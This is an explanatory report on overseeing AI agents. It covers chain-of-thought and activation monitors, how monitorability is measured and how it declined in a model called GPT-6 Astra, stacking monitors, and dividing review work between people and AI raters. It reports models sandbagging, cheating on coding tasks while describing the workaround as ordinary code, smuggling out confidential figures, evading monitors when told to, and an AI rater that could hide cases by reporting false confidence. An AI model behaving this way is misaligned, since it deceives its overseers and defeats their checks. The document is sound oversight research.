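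The false alarms did almost no harm, because the agents usually completed the task anyway. Their frequency is uncertain, though, because two false alarms in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 26% of runs. A run had 17 irreversible actions on average, so two false alarms in 25 runs is roughly one per 200 checks. At that rate, checking all of the company's 100,000 actions would produce about 500 false alarms a day.

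The two leading supervisors also wrote the most. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced 5,906 tokens per check, so it would produce about 590 million tokens a day if it checked every one of the company's actions, and about 6 million if it checked only the 1,009 that a cheaper monitor had flagged. The results come from a single simulated business in which the agents were small models and the failures were honest mistakes. Most of the simulated runs were going to fail, whereas only one in 10,000 of the company's actions is harmful.

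### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, usually together with other parts of the record. It can help when the model's actions are ambiguous, because a model that sandbags may write that it is doing so.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, makes the best-known case for relying on this text. It calls monitoring this text a new and fragile opportunity, and gives two reasons why it might work.

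Hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model has written, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through that text, which serves as the model's working memory. Models learn from human writing, so by default they use words in roughly their ordinary sense. If the worst harms require long planning, some of the plan should be readable in the text.

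The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Monitors have found phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in it. This reason is weaker, because a habit can change with the next model.

Korbak and colleagues caution that the argument shows only that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, not necessarily the incriminating part. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore only weak evidence of safety, although an alarming one is good evidence of a problem.

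They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it. Training that rewards only correct answers could make the written reasoning drift from readable English. Developers might also train the reasoning directly to be shorter or to look inoffensive, which could make it reflect less faithfully how the model reached its decision. Even showing the reasoning to the people who rate a model's answers may have some influence on what the model writes there. And new architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything.

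Korbak and colleagues therefore want developers to measure how well monitors can use the chain of thought, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to release. If the results worsen during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But Korbak and colleagues don't want developers to preserve monitorability regardless of the tradeoffs, because training the reasoning directly might also make models safer.

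OpenAI's monitor turns such a reading into a severity score from 0 to 4, which can be used to flag cases for review. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and the monitor put 34 of them at level 3 or above and another 13.62% at level 1 or 2. Reviewers would have 34 cases to read if the threshold for flagging were level 3, and about 7,400 if it were level 1.

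OpenAI now runs a monitor like this on nearly all tool use by Astra's customers. The monitor works alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, although the company warns that harm can happen before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitoring comes with "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. An earlier version, for agents inside the company, used a full reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to review tens of millions of interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

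### Measuring how much the reasoning reveals

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict something about an agent's behaviour from a source such as its chain of thought. The source has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it.

This differs from faithfulness, which requires the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. A model that multiplies two long numbers may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow the working.

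OpenAI uses three kinds of tests. In an intervention test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint to a problem, and the monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, such as which theorem it used. In an outcome test, the monitor has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats.

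The summary score, g-mean², is in its basic form the hit rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The company's monitor, with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would score 0.90 × 0.99, or 0.89. The score is useful for comparing models but a poor guide to staffing, because if the false-alarm rate rose to 5%, the score would only drop to 0.86, but reviewers would get about 5,000 flags a day instead of 1,009.

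Tests with planted hints can also mislead because some hints that have no effect on the model will seem to work by chance, and the monitor then has nothing to find. Guan and colleagues found that this had produced a false decline in monitorability late in one model's training. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether a hint worked and the rest to score the monitor. With that correction, too few valid problems remained to report a result for the later stages.

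*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that is easier to run. A language model grades the chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores are proxies for monitorability because they don't directly measure whether a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

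### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used the corrected method, so the sampling error that Guan and colleagues found shouldn't explain the difference.

It compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Scores fell for monitors that saw the reasoning, with or without the actions, and rose for monitors that saw only the actions. Part of that rise was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But part of it came from behavior that was no better, as in one test where both models smuggled out confidential figures and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them in more conspicuous places.

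Most of the decline in the reasoning came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed, but not everywhere. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a cheating workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rules.

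Astra also needs less written reasoning to solve problems. AISI measured the difficulty, expressed in minutes, of mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 3.6, though AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. This result weakens the stronger half of the argument by Korbak and colleagues, since models can now do more tasks with no written reasoning to monitor. That half of the argument still has some force, because OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. However, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to.

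OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought in training. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes a word. OpenAI doubts that this architecture explains Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking looping further, until no readable reasoning was left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead an industry standard.

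The decline makes OpenAI's favourable results for Astra harder to interpret. In the simulation of coding tasks, Astra received 34 severe flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less for the monitor to judge. Astra also did better in tests that checked actions directly, which suggests that the improvement is at least partly real.

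OpenAI released the model based on those alignment tests. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations.

Outside companies may see even less of a model's reasoning. During AISI's tests, OpenAI's public interface provided summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. A customer planning to monitor reasoning should check how much of it the supplier will provide.

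### Probing internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

OpenAI uses activation classifiers to look for dangerous biological, chemical or cybersecurity content in its higher-risk uses. If the activation pattern suggests that Astra may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer until a separate check blocks it or lets it continue. A false alarm at this stage only makes the user wait briefly, so the threshold can be low.

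Probes take little extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activations, though OpenAI doesn't publish how much its own probes use. Srikumar and Nguyen reported that the compute overhead of Anthropic's classifiers fell from 23% to about 1%. That is only a rough guide, because judging whether an agent had permission for its four-hundredth action will probably take more compute than spotting a policy violation. OpenAI also has to train and tune its classifiers separately for each model.

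A probe can only recognise patterns like those in its training examples, and these may reflect a conversation's topic more than the user's intention. For example, a security teacher and an attacker can ask about the same software flaw. To account for this, OpenAI's system uses a fast first tier only to detect conversations that touch on risky subjects. A second model then checks whether the content is harmful.

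Probes also give a reviewer little evidence to check, because a reviewer can't compare a score of 0.93 with what the agent did as they could a sentence quoted from its chain of thought. A company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to its activations, so only the supplier can run the probe. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring in case the chain of thought becomes less useful, but it doesn't claim to have a replacement yet.

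### Putting two monitors in a row

Suppose the company sends its monitor's 1,009 daily flags, 9 of them true, to a second monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Reviewers then see only what both monitors flag.

If the monitors err independently, the second one keeps about 8 of the 9 true flags (90%) and 50 of the 1,000 false ones (5%). Reviewers then receive about 58 flags a day, which take about 3 hours to review instead of 50. The pair misses roughly one more harmful action a day than the first monitor alone. The second monitor alone would be worse than the first, with a d′ of 2.9 compared with 3.6, but together they reach about 4.2.

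It is optimistic to assume that the monitors' errors are independent, though, because two language models reading the same transcript may both flag the same harmless clean-up script. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 500 remain, and the reviewers have 25 hours of work instead of 3.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms | Reviewer hours a day |
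|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 8 | 50 | 3 |
| Both must flag, half the false alarms repeated | 8 | 500 | 25 |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 9.9 | 5,950 | 298 |

In the last row, both monitors read everything and either can send a case to the reviewers. The monitors miss almost nothing, but the reviewers have six times as much work as with the first monitor alone. This arrangement makes sense for a small group of actions that could do great damage, such as transfers above a certain sum.

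Claude Code's two stages come surprisingly close to the independent case. gu-log reports that on 10,000 real tool calls, the fast filter had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and the full system 0.4%. The second stage therefore let through about 5% of the filter's false alarms. On real cases in which the agent had overstepped, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with the full system, so the second stage kept about 89% of the true flags, though this figure is rough because there were only 52 such cases. On 1,000 artificial data leaks, the miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

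The 5% was measured on the filter's own false alarms, so it already accounts for any overlap between the two stages' mistakes. A company needs the same measurement for its own pair of monitors. A vendor's false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic is no substitute, because the cases the first monitor wrongly flagged are not typical of that traffic. The company can get the measurement by running the second monitor on flags its reviewers have already judged, and one day's work provides about a thousand of them. The reviewers may share some of the monitors' mistakes, so it is worth having a different person recheck some of the flags.

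The overlap will probably be smaller if the monitors have different inputs, for instance if one reads activations and the other compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions.

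## Divide the cases between people and AI raters

Every flag that passes screening needs a verdict, but a person doesn't have to give all of them. An AI rater is a model that judges a case in place of a reviewer. On many tasks it is more accurate than the people a company can easily hire, yet people still get some cases right that the AI gets wrong. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone.

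Three recent studies tested dividing cases between people and AI raters on realistic tasks. Rishub Jain helped lead the first, at Google DeepMind, and then led the other two. The first study found a clear gain. The later two covered many more kinds of task and found almost no gain.

### The most that routing can gain

To work out how much any routing rule could gain by choosing between the two answers, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, count the cases that only one of the two gets right:

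opportunity Ω = P(person right, AI wrong)

risk R = P(person wrong, AI right)

Suppose the AI's answer counts unless the rule switches the case to a person. A switch gains a correct answer if the case belongs to the opportunity and loses one if it belongs to the risk. If both are right or both are wrong, it changes nothing. So:

accuracy with routing = AI accuracy + share of cases switched from Ω − share of cases switched from R

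A perfect router would switch all of the opportunity and none of the risk, so it would be right whenever the AI or the people were right. Its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus Ω, which equals the people's accuracy plus R. Its gain over the more accurate of the AI and the people is therefore min(Ω, R).

Suppose an AI rater is right on 80% of cases and people are right on 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both fail on 20% × 40% = 8% of cases, and a perfect router reaches 92%. But if people also fail on every case the AI gets wrong, Ω is zero and no router can improve on 80%. The two accuracies are the same in both scenarios, so a company can't determine from them alone whether its reviewers would add anything.

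Shi and colleagues measured the overlap on 3,957 items from eight sets of questions. The questions involved, among other things, checking facts, spotting deceptive messages from AI agents and deciding whether a household robot should carry out a task. Three people judged each item without help, and their most common answer was right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%.

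If their mistakes had been independent, both would have failed on 13% of the items. Both failed on 22%, presumably because some questions are hard for everybody. The opportunity was 12.7%, compared with 21.7% if mistakes had been independent, and the risk was 15.5%. A perfect router would have reached 78.0% accuracy, a gain of 12.7 points.

People's mistakes still had a lower correlation with either model's mistakes (0.41) than the mistakes of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had with each other (0.60). A correlation of 0 means the mistakes are independent, and 1 means they are identical. A router that always picked the better rater for each item would have been right on 78% to 79% of the held-out items when choosing between people and one of the models, and on 75% when choosing between the two models. A person can therefore be a more useful second opinion than another model, even when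 the person is less accurate.

These measures are weak for monitoring because they count a missed harm and a false alarm as equal mistakes. Of the invented company's 1,009 daily flags, 9 involve real harm, so a rater that called every flag harmless would be right 99.1% of the time. The company should count opportunity and risk separately for harmful and harmless cases.

Two of the sets that Shi and colleagues used show how much this matters. In one, trading agents reported to their managers after receiving insider tips, and raters had to say whether each report was deceptive. Sonnet wrongly flagged 31 honest reports that people judged honest, and people wrongly flagged 2 that Sonnet judged honest. But Sonnet caught 4 deceptive reports that people missed, and people caught none that Sonnet missed. Giving all these cases to people instead of Sonnet would mean 29 fewer false alarms but 4 more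 missed lies. That would raise accuracy, but a company might reasonably prefer the extra false alarms to the missed lies.

On the household robot tasks, people were more cautious than Sonnet. Where the task named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet allowed, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people allowed. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted, and Sonnet refused 1 that people accepted. A company worried about harm would want people to decide these cases, and could tolerate the extra refusals.

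### Send people the cases the AI is unsure of

In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the person or the AI will be right about a case, so a router usually relies on the AI's confidence. It accepts the AI's answer if the confidence is above some threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this rule on fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence would claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

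The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split a sentence into its factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61.

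The human verdicts came from 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They did their own online research, and the analysis used about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%, though an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, more than either majority-vote figure.

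With the threshold at 0.62, people decided 280 sentences and the AI the other 1,638. On those 280, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The gain over the AI alone is the share of sentences sent to people times their advantage on them:

280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points

That brings the total from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts.

The rule worked because uncertain cases were much harder for the AI but only somewhat harder for people. The totals imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and people on about 82%. On the uncertain sentences, the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower and people's about 11 points lower, which made people more accurate than the AI. A company should check whether the same reversal occurs in its own cases before it adopts this rule.

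Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. But the gain is unlikely to depend on that exact threshold, because routing beat the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74.

The labour saved depends on how many people vote on each flag. If the company's AI rater were unsure of the same share of flags, people would review about 147 of the 1,009. At three minutes per flag, one person could do this in a little over 7 hours, instead of 50 hours for all of them. With 5.5 votes per flag, the work would take about 40 hours. Using a single rater takes less time but is less accurate. Unassisted individuals in the next experiment were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences. At that accuracy, the gain would be about 1 point instead of 1.6.

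### Show reviewers the evidence and hold back the verdict

The AI rater had already searched the web for every sentence, so Jain and colleagues asked whether some of its work could help the people who received the hard sentences. It might not have helped, because the AI did worse than those people on these sentences.

They set up ten conditions, each with a separate group of about 72 raters. One group worked without help. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a simple form of debate, with one complete AI write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Every group with help also read warnings that the help could be misleading.

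Only the quotations with search results clearly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. To see why, Jain and colleagues split the results by whether the AI's verdict was right. A good form of help raises people's accuracy when the AI is right without lowering it when the AI is wrong. If people do worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than they would alone, they are over-relying on it.

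| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (worked out from the other figures) | 69.8% |

People were swayed most when they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict together. This raised their accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on three fifths of these sentences, so average accuracy rose slightly, which hid the losses on the rest. People also relied too much on a verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning. A verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

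Quotations probably work better because the rater still has to decide whether they support the sentence. They save her the search, and they may be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The debate write-ups and the bare search results neither helped nor hurt the raters, who may have ignored them. The debate write-ups were twice as long as the text in the next longest condition, and Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue both sides, so the 64.9% accuracy in the debate condition is weak evidence of how well a better debate would work.

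Paying raters for accuracy didn't stop them from over-relying on the AI. In another test, raters who got at least 80% of their sentences right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of raters working alone from about 61% to 67%. But raters who were offered the same bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than those working alone.

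Every form of help made people slower, and search results slowed them most. A company should expect quotations to make its reviewers more accurate but not faster.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with quotations and took a majority vote again. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for routing to people without help. However, they opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

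### Practice can remove the benefit

Practice probably explains some of it. By the next round of experiments, the pool of raters had much more experience, and unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. When cases were routed to these raters without any help, overall accuracy was 90.3%. Adding the quotations gave 90.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

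The more persuasive help now made practised raters less accurate. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time alone and 70.0% of the time when they saw everything the AI had produced, including its verdict and confidence. Raters who are more accurate alone have more correct judgements to lose when they defer to the AI.

Dividing the cases was still worthwhile in this round, since practised raters beat the AI on the uncertain sentences with or without help, but the help no longer benefited them. A company that tests a display on new reviewers can't assume it will still suit them a few months later, and may need to take help away as they improve.

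### Wider tests found much smaller gains

People with a search engine are well suited to fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gain on specialist science questions, logic puzzles, long texts, web research and detecting deception. The more than 420 human participants had no expert training, and the AI rater was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

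The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 test items and the human majority on 49.9%. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a rule that always picked the correct rater when either was right could have gained at most about 9 points. The best practical rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 points above the AI alone, or about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the result is also compatible with no gain.

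The rules accepted the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items, so they rarely used people. That was sensible, because unassisted people no longer did better than the AI on the items where it was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of those items, and the people's majority vote was right on 35.2%. Most of the questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people.

Shi and colleagues had more to gain from dividing the cases, since people and models were about equally accurate. They tried three kinds of rule. The first switched to people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, the second took whichever answer came with more confidence, and the third used both confidence scores to predict who would be right. They fitted the thresholds and predictions on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

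They ran the rules in 260 configurations, varying the set of questions, the model, the confidence measure and whether people had help. Even when they picked the best rule for each configuration afterward, it did on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout. This is a demanding comparison, because a company may not know which source is better for a new kind of case. The best rule with unassisted people scored 0.9 points higher than Sonnet alone across all the test items, out of a possible gain of about 12 points.

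Some of the rules rarely or never chose people's answers over Gemini's. The prediction rule chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected Gemini. The threshold rule chose Gemini's answer 98% of the time. A company should check how often its rule overrules the AI, because a combined accuracy close to the AI's own may mean that people are having no effect.

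Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by content. They gave a language model a list of the kinds of question people had answered better in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and used it to choose whether a person or the AI should answer each new question. On average, this did no better than the AI alone. It scored 4.6 points higher on detecting deception but 6.9 points lower on cultural knowledge, which suggests that a list of human strengths drawn from one set of tasks may not fit another.

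### Help can make people repeat the AI's mistakes

The later studies tested kinds of help that showed people the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification. They shuffled the order and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't just pick its top choice. For other raters, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

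Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. The split by whether the model was right looks very different:

| Form of help | Human accuracy when the model was wrong, without help | The same, with help | Change when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

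Because Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, the drop from 36.7% to 20.6% reduces the share of all items on which people could correct it from 12.7% to about 7.1%. People with help were nearly as accurate overall as before, but much less useful for correcting Sonnet. A company that judges a review tool by its reviewers' overall accuracy would miss this decline.

In one item, an assistant gave a user a statistic about eating disorders that only made sense if the user was male. When the user asked about this directly, the assistant replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who worked alone recognised the reply as deceptive. The three raters with help saw a confident explanation of why the reply was truthful, with the correct reading given as an alternative, and two of them called it truthful.

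Showing people alternative answers did little to help them notice when the AI's top answer was wrong. On questions about deception where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they showed people two candidate answers on items where GPT-5-mini was unsure. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

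Dividing the work into smaller questions also caused problems. On the cultural questions in the study by Shi and colleagues, the model filled in 96% of the answers in advance, so people mostly read through its work. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine parts, sent roughly a fifth of the parts to people, and assembled the final answer. This helped with web research and long texts, but the final answers were wrong for all 17 deception items in the final test. The model's questions covered the subject of each conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

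### Why the results differ

| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fact-checking single sentences | Knowledge, reasoning, web research, deception | Eight sets of safety-related questions |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% |
| People alone, by vote | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Opportunity | Not reported | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points over the AI, or 3.6 with quotations | 0.4 points over the AI | −0.3 points on average over the better of the two |
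| Rule tested on new items | No | Yes | Yes |

The studies differ in how well the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right. A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Routing also requires the score to separate right answers from wrong ones. An AI that is right on 65% of cases and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to decide which cases should go to people.

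Researchers measure this separation by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68. On the deception items that Xu and colleagues used, every confidence measure scored about 0.5. Higher confidence did go with higher accuracy on the sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, which used a model trained for a single task and up to 50 runs per item.

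Even a good score for the AI isn't enough to divide the cases, because it doesn't measure how well a person would do on them. When Sonnet's five runs disagreed on a cultural question, people won 33 of their disagreements with Sonnet and lost 17. On the reasoning puzzles where its runs disagreed, people won 11 and lost 17. A company with several kinds of case therefore probably needs a separate rule for each.

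Routing by confidence also fails whenever the AI is confidently wrong, which seems to happen most in the cases that matter to a monitor. Shi and colleagues compared a confidence-based router with two versions of their content-based router. On the three sets about unsafe actions and deception, all three routers missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five sets, they missed only 3% to 4%. In 39 of the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five, and the rule never let people correct it.

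The later studies also tested different forms of help, and neither included quotations without a verdict, the only form that worked for Jain and colleagues. The later results therefore don't contradict that finding, but they don't show whether it extends beyond fact-checking. It is unclear what the equivalent of a quotation would be when checking whether an agent is hiding something, but the closest might be the instruction, the action and the result, copied word for word from the log.

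Shi and colleagues collected the judgements with and without help in separate rounds, and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. On the household robot tasks, 11 people gave all 1,920 unassisted judgements, while 43 people worked with the smaller questions. Differences between the groups could account for some of the apparent effect of the help.

They probably don't account for all of it. A weaker group should do worse in both kinds of cases, but the people with help did worse when the model was wrong and better when it was right, as one would expect if they were following the model. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern among raters who worked at the same time.

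Shi and colleagues also caught two errors in their own data that a company could easily make. On one set, the unassisted group had about seven votes per question and the other groups had about three. More votes make a majority more accurate, so help looked harmful. On another set, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, which made help look better than it was.

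### Whether to keep people once AI raters are better

These numbers make it easy to argue for dropping human raters. In the data from Xu and colleagues, people were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, but the totals imply that they were wrong where it was right on about 28%. Using people instead of the AI on every item would have lowered accuracy by 19 points. Jain and colleagues accept that if AI alone keeps beating people and AI together, there will be little reason to keep people in most decisions.

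They give reasons to expect that people will still be needed. AI models have uneven abilities, so a rater that is better on average can still be worse on some kinds of case. People and AI also have different weaknesses, so a system that learns to exploit one rater's blind spots might not get past the other. The lower overlap between people's mistakes and a model's gives this argument some support, but only while people judge independently. If reviewers mostly approve what an AI rater shows them, the company no longer gets the second opinion it pays for.

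The second reason is Jain and colleagues' argument that people are by definition the better judges of what people want, especially in situations that nobody has met before. This is convincing when someone is judging their own wishes, but a hired rater usually has to guess someone else's. In one of the datasets that Shi and colleagues used, raters guessed which of two replies a user had preferred. On the held-out items, people chose correctly 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%, although neither saw the earlier conversation, which might have helped people more than Sonnet. The argument supports letting people set the rules that AI raters apply more than it supports having people judge every case.

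Their last reason for using human raters is that a capable AI rater might deliberately give false verdicts, even if it was accurate on past cases. People can lie and sabotage too, but organisations have long experience of guarding against this. The argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate, so it holds even if dividing cases between people and AI raters doesn't improve accuracy.

The company also needs to send people some cases that the AI rater is sure about. If the AI's own confidence decides what people see, a dishonest or badly mistaken rater can keep a case from them by reporting high confidence. If the AI rater settles 862 of the 1,009 flags, checking a random 5% of those adds 43 flags, or about two hours of work a day. Reviewers should give their own answer before they see the AI's, so that it doesn't influence them.

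A sample like this misses most individual mistakes, so a person should still judge every flag on an irreversible action, however confident the AI is.

As AI raters improve, it will also become harder to tell whether they or the human reviewers are right. Jain and colleagues used trained fact-checkers to check each sentence, but they expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI approaches and passes expert ability. A company will then find it difficult to show whether it still needs its reviewers.

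## Break the work into parts that a person can check

Some flags are too hard for the company's reviewers to judge, such as one about an agent that has rewritten a payment system over 400 actions. The company can give reviewers an easier question by splitting the work into small pieces, having another AI point to a specific fault, or training the agent to write work that a weaker checker can follow. Researchers developed these methods mainly to train AI systems on tasks that people struggle to grade, so little of the evidence comes from monitoring agents.

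### Splitting a question into smaller ones

Decomposition, or splitting a task into parts, relies on people checking each part on its own. People can often judge a small piece of work well when they have all the information they need in front of them.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training procedure on this idea, called iterated amplification. It involves a person, H, and a model, X, which gives random answers at the start:

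1. H receives a question and asks X a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. X answers, and H asks more questions, up to a fixed number.
3. H uses the answers to work out an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on many of these questions and final answers, until it can give such answers without H.
5. H and the improved X start again.

At first X is no help, so H can answer only easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones for X to answer, and X learns the harder answers too. As long as H and several copies of X do better together than X does alone, X has better answers to learn from. If all goes well, X ends up answering roughly as a vast team of copies of H would.

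Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model, X, learned them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. X needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the human, H, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can split up real problems.

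*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting up the work of evaluating an AI agent. A reward model learns to predict people's ratings, so developers can train an agent on far more examples than people could rate. In recursive reward modelling, people first train a simple agent this way, then use it to help them rate a more capable agent, which in turn helps them rate the next. To rate a fantasy novel, for instance, a person might use agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

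This is closer to a reviewer's job, because a reviewer also starts with finished work. But the list of things to check has to be complete. If nobody rates some aspect of the novel, the new agent may handle that aspect in any way that improves its ratings on the others. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent draft the list and another look for omissions.

### Summarising books the raters hadn't read

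*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to whole novels, which averaged over 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, until a single summary covered the book.

People wrote some summaries for the model to imitate, and chose the better of two summaries it had written. They checked each summary only against the text it directly summarized, which was either a passage or a set of lower-level summaries. Each example would have been over 50 times as expensive if they had read the entire book first.

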